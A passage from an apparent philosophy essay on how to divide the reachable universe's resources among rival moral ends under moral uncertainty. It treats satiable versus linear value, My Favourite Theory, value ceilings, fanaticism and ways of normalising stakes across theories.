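So far all the ends have had the same value function, but mixed cases are probably more realistic. Suppose one end is linear, so its value equals the share it receives. The other is satiable, and a share b gives it a value of 1 − e^(−b/s), where s is one millionth of the surplus. One millionth of the surplus gives this end 63% of its maximum value, two millionths give it 86%, and three give it 95%. Each end has a credence of 0.5.

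The expected value is 0.5(1 − b) + 0.5(1 − e^(−b/s)). The satiable end should go on receiving resources until its marginal value, e^(−b/s)/s, has fallen to 1, which is what a unit is worth to the linear end. Solving for b gives

b = s·ln(1/s),

and since the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, the satiable end should get about 14 millionths of the surplus. This leaves it one millionth short of everything it wants, and costs the linear end 0.0014% of its value. The expected value of the split is 0.99999, against 0.5 for giving everything to either end.

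If an estimated 20 billion galaxies are reachable, 14 millionths of them is about 276,000 galaxies. For a more modest end that needed only one galaxy to be 63% fulfilled, the best share would be about 24 galaxies.

Lowering the credence in the satiable end hardly changes the best split. If the satiable end has credence p and the linear end has credence q, the satiable end's best share is s·ln(p/(q·s)). With p at 1%, the share is 9.2 millionths, and the satiable end is still 99.99% satisfied. With p at one in 100,000, the share is 2.3 millionths, which is enough for 90%. The satiable end gets nothing only when the odds against it reach a million to one. Ferguson and Gilstein's solution for bettors with exponential value has the same logarithmic form, and those bettors stake the same amount whatever their wealth.

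The calculation assumes that fully satisfying the satiable end is worth as much as giving the linear end the entire surplus. If the linear end's stakes are a thousand times higher, the satiable share falls to 6.9 millionths of the surplus, which still achieves 99.9% of that end's maximum value. If they are a million times higher, the share falls to zero. A linear view has stakes that high if it agrees with the satiable view about the value of the first tiny unit of resources and values every later unit equally. The satiable end can therefore get nearly full satisfaction or nothing, depending on whether the two views are assumed to agree about the value of the first unit or of the entire surplus.

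An end could also have both kinds of value. Suppose that half the value of each of the three original ends is satiable in this way and the other half is linear, with credences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again. The pluralist end should then get about 14 millionths of the surplus, the perfectionist end about 13 millionths, and the hedonistic end the remaining 99.997%. Compared with giving the hedonistic end everything, this raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.75, because the two tiny shares provide half of what pluralists and perfectionists value. Beyond those shares, only the linear parts affect the allocation, so the rest goes to the end with the largest product of credence and stakes.

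### Following the most probable theory is a different rule

Going all-in because expected value favours it is easy to confuse with acting on the theory one finds most likely, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson and Torpman defended a version of that rule in 2014. Both rules lead to 100/0/0 in the linear example, but My Favourite Theory ignores how value grows and how much is at stake, so it would lead to the same split in every row of the table.

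The rules can lead to very different allocations. If credence is 0.51 in the satiable end and 0.49 in the linear end, My Favourite Theory gives 20 billion galaxies to the satiable end, which needs only 276,000. The expected value is 0.51, when a split could achieve almost 1. A bettor who maximises expected value doesn't always back the likeliest winner either. In another of Ferguson and Gilstein's examples, four horses have chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%. A bettor with an exponent of 0.9, who can keep her original money whatever happens, puts 87% on the first and 13% on the second. She bets nothing on the third, the likeliest winner, because it pays only two dollars for each dollar staked.

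My Favourite Theory also depends on how one counts theories, because dividing a view into versions can change which theory is most likely. MacAskill and Ord point out that the rule's advice can then change even though every version of the divided view still recommends the same act.

Suppose the whole surplus goes to the end with the highest credence. Dividing the 0.5 credence in the hedonistic end between two versions at 0.25 each could then redirect every galaxy, because the pluralist end would become the favourite with 0.3. Under linear value, this relabelling doesn't change expected value. If both versions value the same minds, filling the galaxies with those minds still scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

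The best allocation does change if the versions of hedonism favour different minds, as they well might. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that two people who both accept classical utilitarianism could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Suppose each version values the other's favourite minds at a fraction f of its own. Going all-in on one version then scores 0.25(1 + f), which beats the pluralist's 0.3 only if f is above 0.2. The allocation ought to depend on f, because the versions disagree about what is worth making. If f is zero, the two versions get 25% each under logarithmic value, so the hedonistic total stays at 50%, but under square-root value the total drops from 66% to 49%.

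Gustafsson and Torpman tried to fix how theories are counted by treating two as one only if the decision-maker is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply that this leaves every real person with a tiny credence in her favourite theory. They imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, even on a question where all 98 versions disagree with it.

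Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, rejects this objection. If the 98 versions clearly belong together, he argues, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory could adopt it. If they don't, the objection appears to assume that one should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule that can lead to cyclic choices. He also suggests that a theory with an arbitrary number in it may deserve to be at a disadvantage. The reply about grouping is a fair challenge, but it doesn't supply the grouping. Until somebody does, anyone using My Favourite Theory to divide the surplus would have to decide how many kinds of hedonism there are before allocating any stars.

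Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon shift her to 60/40, though not in which direction. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always picks the bold option. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so on that theory the bold plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the safe plan. She therefore follows a plan that both theories rank below always choosing the safe option. This argument never compares one theory's units with another's, and avoiding such comparisons was the main attraction of My Favourite Theory.

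## Do hedonistic, pluralist and perfectionist values show diminishing returns?

People who choose the same end can still disagree about whether its value levels off as its share of resources grows. One hedonist might add up all the pleasure in the universe, another might care about the average, and a third might think the total's value has an upper limit, so they would want very different shares of the same galaxies.

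### Pleasure

On total hedonism, the simplest version, a world's value is its total pleasure minus its total suffering. Two similar galaxies can support twice as much bliss as one. The billionth blissful being enjoys its life as much as the first, so it seems to add as much value. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Seth Herd asked who is worth less than the others if value doesn't add up linearly.

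MacAskill and Moorhouse describe linear views as separable, meaning that each region of space and time contributes its own value whatever happens elsewhere. Some arrangement of matter must then be the most efficient, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might fill a planet, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Separability may not hold exactly for small regions, because a growing civilisation can gain from specialisation and trade, but MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that such gains even out across many galaxies.

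Average hedonism might not show diminishing returns, even though a galaxy of blissful people has the same average well-being as a planet of equally blissful people. In the symposium, MacAskill imagines "Mr Utility Monster", a being whose well-being rises in proportion to the resources it receives. Giving it the whole surplus raises the average in proportion too, because total well-being goes up while the number of people stays the same. If a hundred billion people have ever lived and the Monster gains one unit of well-being per galaxy, ten billion galaxies would raise the average by 0.1, and twenty billion would raise it by 0.2.

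The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that extra resources surely benefit a fixed population less and less. MacAskill agreed about present technology, but thought this might change if people could extend their lives indefinitely and well-being were proportional to the number of happy years. Whether average hedonism shows diminishing returns therefore depends partly on what technology makes possible. If every mind's well-being eventually levels off as it gets more resources, average value levels off too.

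In 1983 Hurka proposed the variable value view, a compromise between total and average hedonism. It multiplies average well-being by a function of population size that rises at first and then flattens. Extra people therefore count almost as they do under total hedonism while the population is small, and almost as they do under average hedonism once it is large.

### A mixture of goods

Many pluralists care about variety. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future of almost entirely identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible, and point out that it could lose nearly all its value if variety matters. David Manheim suggested in the Tremlett symposium that, in that case, a limited number of people could be enough to achieve most of the possible value.

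How quickly a pluralist's returns diminish depends on how many worthwhile ways of life there are. If there were a million equally good kinds of civilisation and each needed one galaxy, value would rise linearly up to a million galaxies and then stay flat. A pluralist would then need only 0.005% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. But the number of possible civilisations is far larger than 20 billion, so they probably won't run out. It seems more likely that each new civilisation would resemble earlier ones a little more closely and add a little less value. That gives a concave curve, though nobody knows how concave.

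MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, so that a single low score makes the total value low. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are five factors and each score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of such futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more.

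The independence assumption is doubtful, since a wise civilisation would probably do well on several factors at once. If all five scores rose and fell together, the expected value would be about 0.17. That is still low, because the model multiplies the five scores, which compounds any shortfall.

The product model describes how well a civilisation uses its resources, but not how value grows with the amount of resources. Suppose value is the square root of happiness times knowledge, and one unit of resources buys one unit of either. With 100 units, an even division yields 50, a 90/10 division yields 30, and spending everything on happiness yields nothing. Each good has diminishing returns when the other is held fixed. But 200 units divided evenly yield 100, so value grows linearly with total resources when they are divided evenly. A pluralist who accepts this formula has a strong reason to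 divide resources between happiness and knowledge, but no reason to be content with a small share of the surplus.

Without the square root, returns would increase, since fifty units of each good would yield 2,500 and a hundred of each would yield 10,000. Tyler John, another symposium participant, noted that value can grow faster than resources on views where a world's value depends on how its parts fit together. MacAskill and Moorhouse find such views very implausible, partly because someone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster.

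A pluralist also has to decide whether the goods must occur in the same life or only in the same universe. Suppose half of a 100-unit surplus supports minds that are in bliss but know nothing, and the other half supports minds that know a great deal but feel nothing. If the square-root formula applies to the universe as a whole, this universe scores 50. If it applies to each life separately, every life scores zero, and so does the universe. Giving every mind both goods yields 50 in either case.

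The second reading seems closer to what pluralists care about. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of someone whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain. Her well-being may be far below that of people without such a problem, and the happiness of a stranger in another galaxy doesn't change that. Regions of pure bliss and regions of pure excellence might therefore satisfy a hedonist and a perfectionist but leave a pluralist with nothing, even though every good on the pluralist's list exists somewhere. If value adds up life by life, total value is linear in the number of well-rounded lives.

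### Excellence

A perfectionist has to decide how to combine the excellence of many individuals. Hurka compares adding it up, averaging it, and judging a world by its most excellent individuals.

A perfectionist who adds up excellence across lives will value twice as many great lives twice as much. One who averages it has reason to give all resources to a few extraordinary minds. Value then grows linearly with resources only if those minds can keep improving in proportion to what they receive, as Mr Utility Monster does.

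Hurka finds in Nietzsche a rule he calls maximax, on which value depends on the perfection of the few most perfect individuals. On this rule, value would be linear in resources only if the greatest achievement improved in proportion to the number of galaxies used to produce it. Physics makes that unlikely. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a signal between opposite ends of a mind that size would take at least that long. The expansion of space will also eventually cut most groups of galaxies off from one another, so no single project could use the whole surplus.

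The other galaxies could still host separate attempts at greatness, but more attempts would improve the best one only slowly. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 billion will be about 6.5. Twenty million times as many attempts would therefore only double the best attempt's distance above the average. Returns would diminish more slowly if quality had a fat tail, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect value does in general. The quality of the best attempt might then grow with, for example, the square root of the number of attempts.

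Perfectionist views that add up excellence could also show diminishing returns if there is only so much to achieve. For example, a law of physics can be discovered for the first time only once. If only first discoveries count, and each takes twice the resources of the one before, going from one galaxy to 20 billion would yield only about 34 more discoveries. Value would then be logarithmic in resources, the case in which each moral view's share of resources roughly matches one's credence in it.

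But many perfectionists value understanding as well as discovery. If it is good for a mind to grasp quantum physics, it is good for a second mind in another galaxy to grasp it too, so value grows linearly again. Achievement is harder to classify. People will never run out of difficult goals, because they can always invent a harder game, but mastering an invented game may matter less than proving a great theorem. A commenter in the symposium mentioned that Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* discusses a similar worry, that post-humans might have nothing objectively interesting left to do even if engineers made sure they never felt bored.

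### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Most of the diminishing returns so far have come from details of each end, but some people think that all value has a ceiling, whatever it consists of. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people at any time, living on Earth or wherever else they choose. Everyone is wonderfully happy and almost completely free, and war and environmental destruction have ended. Many people would say that this future has a large part of the value any future could have, even though it uses a tiny fraction of the reachable stars. If they are right, every end is resource-satiable and dividing the surplus is easy.

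MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most ceilings don't have this effect. A ceiling most naturally applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably much larger than the part anyone can observe, may be infinite, and probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity's descendants would then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to the resources they use.

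Suppose that *n* galaxies full of good lives are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so that one galaxy is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and no number is worth more than 1. If the rest of the universe is empty, nine galaxies achieve 90% of the possible value. But if good lives already fill 20 trillion galaxies elsewhere, using half of our 20 billion galaxies achieves 50.02% of what using all of them would add, so value is practically linear in the number we use.

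This argument fails for some curves. If each new galaxy closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling, the curve has the same shape from any starting point. The 20 trillion galaxies elsewhere would shrink the amount we could add to almost nothing, but our first ten galaxies would still provide 99.9% of that amount.

It also matters how confident one is that other civilisations exist. On the *n*/(*n* + 1) formula, filling all our galaxies adds almost 1 if the universe is otherwise empty, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ if 20 trillion other galaxies are flourishing. Even if the chance of an empty universe is only one in a billion, nearly all the expected value of our actions comes from that case, where nine galaxies are enough for 90% of the maximum value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is very likely that there are other civilisations, but the argument needs much more certainty than that. Still, it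 is uncomfortable to let the fate of 20 billion galaxies depend on a one-in-a-billion possibility. The point also does not apply to views with a ceiling so high that filling our galaxies would be a small step towards it even in an empty universe, because those views are close to linear either way.

### Averages and inequality in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a related result for many views that have no ceiling. An axiology is a theory of which worlds are better than others. An additive axiology, such as total hedonism, treats a world's value as the sum of separate contributions from each individual. Average utilitarianism is non-additive because how much a new person adds depends on how well off everyone else is.

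Suppose *N* individuals exist whatever we do, with average welfare *c*. Adding *n* people with welfare *w* raises the average by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*N* + *n*). If *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator hardly changes, so the increase is almost proportional to *n*. An average utilitarian therefore makes nearly the same choices as a critical-level utilitarian, who values each new life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level, here *c*.

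In their example, ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers raising the ten billion to 2, however many new people we could create. But if there are also 10²⁰ other individuals with welfare 0, she prefers creating the new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them, which is also the threshold for a total utilitarian.

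Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable value views. They also show that several egalitarian views come to agree with prioritarianism. One exception ranks people from worst off to best off and reduces the weight on each successive person's welfare by a constant factor. In a large world, this view leads to what they call the Snobbish Conclusion, which they say seems crazy to them. Adding one excellent life that is slightly worse than the best existing lives can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

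In an earlier version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) estimated that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived in the past 66 million years, assuming 100 billion alive at any time and a tenth of them dying each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. Both estimates of the unaffected population are far larger than the number of people affected by most present choices.

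Dividing the surplus is a far-reaching choice, and Tarsney and Thomas note that such choices leave fewer individuals unaffected. They cite Bostrom's estimate that settling the stars could support at least 10³² century-long human lives. Suppose the only unaffected individuals are 5 × 10²⁰ animals with welfare near zero. Then 10²² people with welfare 1 would bring the average to 0.95, and adding the remaining 99.99999999% of the possible population could hardly raise it further. Average views therefore become linear in population only if there are enormous numbers of aliens. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that the unaffected population is orders of magnitude larger than everyone who could ever live in our future. But someone unsure about this faces the same problem as with a universe-wide ceiling, because the size of our population makes far more difference to the average if there are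 no aliens.

### Counting only the difference we make

Someone who wants value to level off could ignore the rest of the universe and cap the value of the difference our civilisation makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the cap would have to be low, because with a high one, value would be nearly linear over the resources we can reach. A low cap fits the intuition about common-sense utopia, but it conflicts with the very plausible principle of stochastic dominance.

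One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant civilisation has filled ten galaxies with good lives, and otherwise it has filled none. We can choose a safe plan, which fills four galaxies in either case, or a gamble, which fills fifteen if the civilisation has filled none and zero if it has filled ten.

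| Galaxies full of good lives | Distant civilisation filled none | Distant civilisation filled ten |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 4 | 14 |
| Gamble | 15 | 10 |

The gamble guarantees a universe with at least ten good galaxies and has a 50% chance of reaching fifteen. The safe plan has a 50% chance of leaving only four and never reaches fifteen. The gamble therefore dominates, meaning it is at least as likely as the safe plan to reach any given number of good galaxies, and sometimes more likely. But if we count only our own contribution, and each galaxy we fill closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling, the safe plan scores 0.94 and the gamble 0.50. We would then choose the safe plan even though it is worse for the universe.

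A similar proposal is to count only the part of the universe that one's actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas call this a causal domain restriction, and in the 2020 version they give an example of what goes wrong. Alice and Bob both want to maximise average welfare among the individuals each of them can affect. Alice acts first and can create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before Bob's choice affects anyone, or one person with welfare −1, who will live in Bob's future. Bob then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

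If Alice creates the person with welfare 0, Bob ignores that person and creates one person with welfare 6, so Alice's average is 3. If she creates the person with welfare −1, Bob creates three people with welfare 5 to dilute the bad life, and her average is 3.5, so she creates the bad life. Both would have preferred to this outcome the person with welfare 0 followed by three people with welfare 5, which gives Alice an average of 3.75 and Bob an average of 5.

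Ceilings on the value of the whole universe could also make the best action today depend on how well life went in ancient societies or alien civilisations, as *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, points out. Most people would regard the quality of those lives as irrelevant to the choice.

### Gambling a good future on a vast one

The main objection to linear value is that it favours gambles most people would consider reckless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Common-sense utopia takes up about one of the 10²² reachable stars, so on a linear view the gamble is around 10¹⁷ times better.

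Linear views also face problems when the probabilities are not tiny. In the Tremlett symposium, MacAskill compared a guaranteed utopia with a gamble that had a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view the gamble has twice the expected value, but he thought taking it would be problematic. He called such gambles the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

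Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets very unlikely but enormous outcomes dominate decisions. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that using expected value across moral theories has the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one can accept both a linear view of value and a moral rule against fanatical gambles. That helps with the choice between utopia and extinction, but it is awkward for anyone dividing the surplus by expected value, because the rule forbids acting on the expected values they rely on.

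A ceiling on value solves the problem more directly. It also solves the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who values the prize linearly should pay any finite price to play. Mogensen added that if the standard axioms of expected utility are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, they require value to be bounded.

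But ceilings lead to the opposite mistake. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless or timid, or else deny that betterness is transitive. Their argument starts with a guaranteed good outcome and repeatedly swaps it for one that is ten times as good but 0.1% less likely. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 10,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000, and the prize is 10^10,000 times as good as the original. If every swap is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last gamble must be better than the original guarantee, and it is reckless to rank it that way.

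Avoiding this conclusion means refusing one of the swaps, which means turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. For example, if each additional galaxy closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum value, someone who has ten galaxies for certain would refuse a 99.8% chance of 20 billion. Recklessness and timidity both look irrational. Giving up transitivity means accepting that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

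MacAskill said in the symposium that views with diminishing value are "also really problematic", and that he has no positive view he is excited about. John pressed him on this, saying it would be very strange if 10¹² people were great and any more people added nothing.

Lukas Gloor, another commenter, suggested that common-sense utopia appeals to people partly because those alive today survive in it. If so, some of the resistance to MacAskill's gamble comes from wanting to protect existing people. That reason doesn't apply to the surplus, because humans are already provided for. If everyone now alive is safe either way, choosing a 10% chance of twenty more flourishing solar systems over one more for certain looks much less reckless. The intuitions against linear value are therefore probably weaker evidence about the surplus than about the survival of humanity. Some of those intuitions remain,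 though, since few people would give up a guaranteed galaxy of flourishing lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of two billion galaxies.

### When a classical utilitarian might still face diminishing returns

Someone who values pleasure linearly might still have a use for resources that brings diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention three possibilities.

She might try to produce an infinite amount of value, if physics allows it. She would investigate the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy used in the search would add less to the chance of success. She might also engage in acausal trade, in which civilisations too far apart to communicate each predict what the other would do and promote some of the other's values in return. She would trade with the most valuable partners first, so later ones would offer less. Or she might think that our universe is a simulation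 and try to trade with whoever is running it, starting with the most likely candidates.

These ideas are speculative, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they need more study. They also doubt that returns would diminish. Under some ways of representing infinite value, one infinite amount can be greater than another, so a utilitarian who had found a way to create infinite value would want to create as much of it as possible.

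Even if returns diminish, she might always want more resources. If infinite value is possible, any increase in the chance of achieving it is worth more to her than any finite amount of pleasure. So she would want every galaxy for the search, as long as each one improved the odds.

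## How are the stakes of rival theories compared?

To divide the surplus, a decision-maker needs to know her credences, the shape of each value function, and how a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on another. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) illustrates the problem of comparing units with two populations. Population A has four people with an average well-being of 50, for a total of 200. Population B has sixteen people with an average of 25, for a total of 400. Someone with equal credence in the average view and the total view might prefer B because it is 25 worse on the average view but 200 better on the total view. But the average view determines only a ranking of populations and the ratios between differences in their value. Multiplying all its numbers by a million preserves both the ranking and the ratios, but makes A the better choice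 by a wide margin.

Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero points and in the size of a degree. The choice of zero doesn't affect the decision, because adding 100 to every value on one theory raises the expected value of every option equally. The choice of unit can change the decision, so calculating expected value across theories requires a normalisation, a rule for choosing units.

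Some philosophers, including John Broome, think the stakes of most pairs of theories cannot be compared. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that people have intuitions about many of these comparisons, and that sceptics cannot explain those intuitions. Their example is a woman who gives her family's welfare extra weight and then comes to suspect that everyone counts equally. If her reason is that it is arbitrary whom she is related to, she should probably raise strangers to the weight her family had. If her reason is that equal weight seems a simpler theory, she should probably lower her family to the weight strangers had. It would be odd for her to start valuing strangers a million times more than before.

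### Four places to anchor the scale

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare methods of normalisation using three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. Value has no limits on the first view, both an upper and a lower bound on the second, and only an upper bound on the third.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
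| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The table assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. Common-sense utopia then has an average value of about 0.53, so getting it for certain is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this choice entirely arbitrary. One could just as well assume that the views share the same gap between the worst and best futures, or between the worst future and extinction.

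A more complicated method compares the views in pairs, using what each pair has in common. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both add up bad things without limit, so they plausibly agree on how bad a given amount of suffering is. The two bounded views agree on every choice between good futures, so they plausibly agree on how good it is to reach the upper bound. Together, these comparisons give the worst future a value of −10,000 on the unbounded view. The best future is as good on that view as the worst is bad, so it is worth 10,000 there but only 1 on the other two views.

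MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider two policies. A safety-focused policy has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused policy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table shows the results of applying four methods to these numbers, with a near-best future as the best outcome and dystopia as the worst. The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

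| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Full range from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whatever each pair has in common | 167 | 1,667 |

If the views are scaled to have the same gap in value between extinction and the best outcome, the upside-focused policy is terrible on the view bounded only above, because a 10% chance of dystopia lowers expected value by 1,000 units. Under pairwise matching, the stakes are so much higher on the unbounded view that they outweigh this loss.

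MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried variance normalisation, which rescales each value function so that all of them vary equally across the outcomes the decision-maker thought possible. The two policies then scored nearly the same, with safety slightly ahead.

They draw no strong conclusion, but they think variance normalisation and pairwise matching are the most plausible methods of their kinds. Under both, a choice between good futures has higher stakes on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Most choices about how to divide the surplus are of this kind.

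### What a larger universe does to the scale

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject methods that anchor the scale to the best or worst feasible future, because these depend on the size of the reachable universe. Suppose the whole reachable universe is worth 1 on a linear, unbounded view, and astronomers then find that it is a billion times larger than they thought. Each galaxy would count for a billionth as much on that view, although neither the galaxy nor the theory had changed. Around the 1920s, cosmologists did begin to appreciate that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using such a method would have had to cut the view's weight in decisions of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call absurd.

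They also mention a way to resist the conclusion that more is at stake on unbounded views. Suppose two people, one with linear values and one with satiable values, bargain over who will control resources before they know how large their universe is. The person with linear values has far more to gain in a universe of 20 billion galaxies than in a universe of ten galaxies, so she would give up all ten in the small universe for a slightly larger share of the large one. By the same reasoning, she would give up her influence over 20 billion galaxies for more influence in universes where vastly more, perhaps infinitely more, is achievable. If the bargain is binding, linear views should have very little influence over the surplus.

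This reply doesn't justify the anchored methods. Under the bargain, linear views should gain influence if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, but the anchored methods give them less weight. The bargain is also hypothetical. The person with linear values gives up real galaxies for control of universes that may not exist, and how much she should give up depends on the probability she assigned to those universes before she knew any physics.

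### Giving theories an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge methods of comparing stakes by a "principle of equal say", on which two theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. Suppose average and total utilitarianism agree about the stakes in worlds with only one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then enormous on the total view and tiny on the average view, so the total view decides nearly everything, even for someone who thinks it unlikely. If the two instead agree about the stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view decides nearly everything, so both choices seem biased toward one theory.

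Anchoring to the full range fails the same test. Sophie has 1% credence that lying is always wrong and 99% in a bounded utilitarianism that runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If both theories have the same range, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. On this method, Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. The method favours any theory that sorts nearly all options into two classes, good and bad. A satiable end is rather like that, since it is either roughly satisfied or not.

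Variance normalisation avoids this result because it scales down values that cluster at two extremes, which have a high variance. It requires a probability distribution over options, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities a person would assign before she had any evidence. They apply the method across every decision she might face. Normalising separately for each decision would give every decision equal stakes on every theory, and could lead her to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

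The principle of equal say is open to dispute. Theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and if little is at stake according to some theory, an accurate scale should reflect that. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare.

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes comparing stakes using the decision-maker's own desires. The decision-maker asks how much she desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. This gives her a single scale, but if her desires level off while value on a linear theory keeps rising, a vast future will count for less than that theory implies.

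### The satiable end and the factor K

Take the earlier pair of a satiable end and a linear end with equal credence, where s is one millionth of the surplus. If the whole surplus is worth K on the linear view, while the satiable end's maximum stays at 1, the satiable end's best share changes from s·ln(1/s) to

b = s·ln(1/(sK)),

which leaves it short of full satisfaction by exactly sK.

| K | Satiable end's share, in millionths | Galaxies out of 20 billion | Satisfaction |
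|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 276,000 | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 138,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 46,000 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 0.7 | 14,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each tenfold increase in K takes away another 2.3 millionths, so K has to be very large before the satiable end loses much.

If the two views agree on the value of the whole surplus, K is 1. Under variance normalisation, K depends on the probabilities assigned to different outcomes. If every division of the surplus between the two ends was equally likely beforehand, the satiable end would almost always have had plenty. Its value would hardly vary, so the method would magnify it, making K about 1/400 and the satiable end's best share about 20 millionths. Suppose instead that the satiable end had an even chance of full satisfaction and the linear end a one-in-a-million chance of getting everything, and that each would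 otherwise get nothing. K would then be about 500 and the satiable end's best share about 7.6 millionths. In both cases, the satiable end gets more than 99.9% of the value it could.

We could also set the scales so that the two views agree on the value of the first tiny unit of resources, which makes K a million and gives the linear end everything. This seems natural because hedonists and pluralists mostly agree about what to do today. But someone with a satiable ideal might say that a universe with one flourishing civilisation is as much better than an empty one as a hedonist thinks a full universe is, and nothing in the shape of her value function shows that she is wrong.

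A decision-maker could average over her doubts about K, but the result depends on which end's unit she holds fixed. Suppose she thinks K is equally likely to be 1 or a million. If she holds the satiable end's unit fixed, K averages about 500,000, and the satiable end gets 0.7 millionths of the surplus, which leaves it half satisfied. If she holds the linear end's unit fixed, the satiable end's maximum is worth either 1 or a millionth, about 0.5 on average, and that end gets 13 millionths of the surplus, which leaves it almost completely satisfied.

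MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord offer a way to avoid this problem by treating the strength of moral reasons as a real quantity, measured on a scale independent of any particular theory. Uncertainty about K then becomes uncertainty about which of several distinct theories is true. Someone unsure how important bliss is divides her credence among versions of hedonism that give it different importance, and keeps the satiable end's unit fixed.

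### When an improbable theory takes everything

If two theories can be identical except in how much is at stake, then for any theory there is another on which everything matters a thousand times more, and another on which everything matters a trillion times more. Maximizing expected value across theories is then fanatical, because a theory with tiny credence can determine every decision if its stakes are high enough. With a credence of one in a billion in the linear end and almost all the rest in the satiable end, a decision-maker would give every galaxy to the linear end once K reaches 10¹⁵, even though she is almost certain that end is mistaken.

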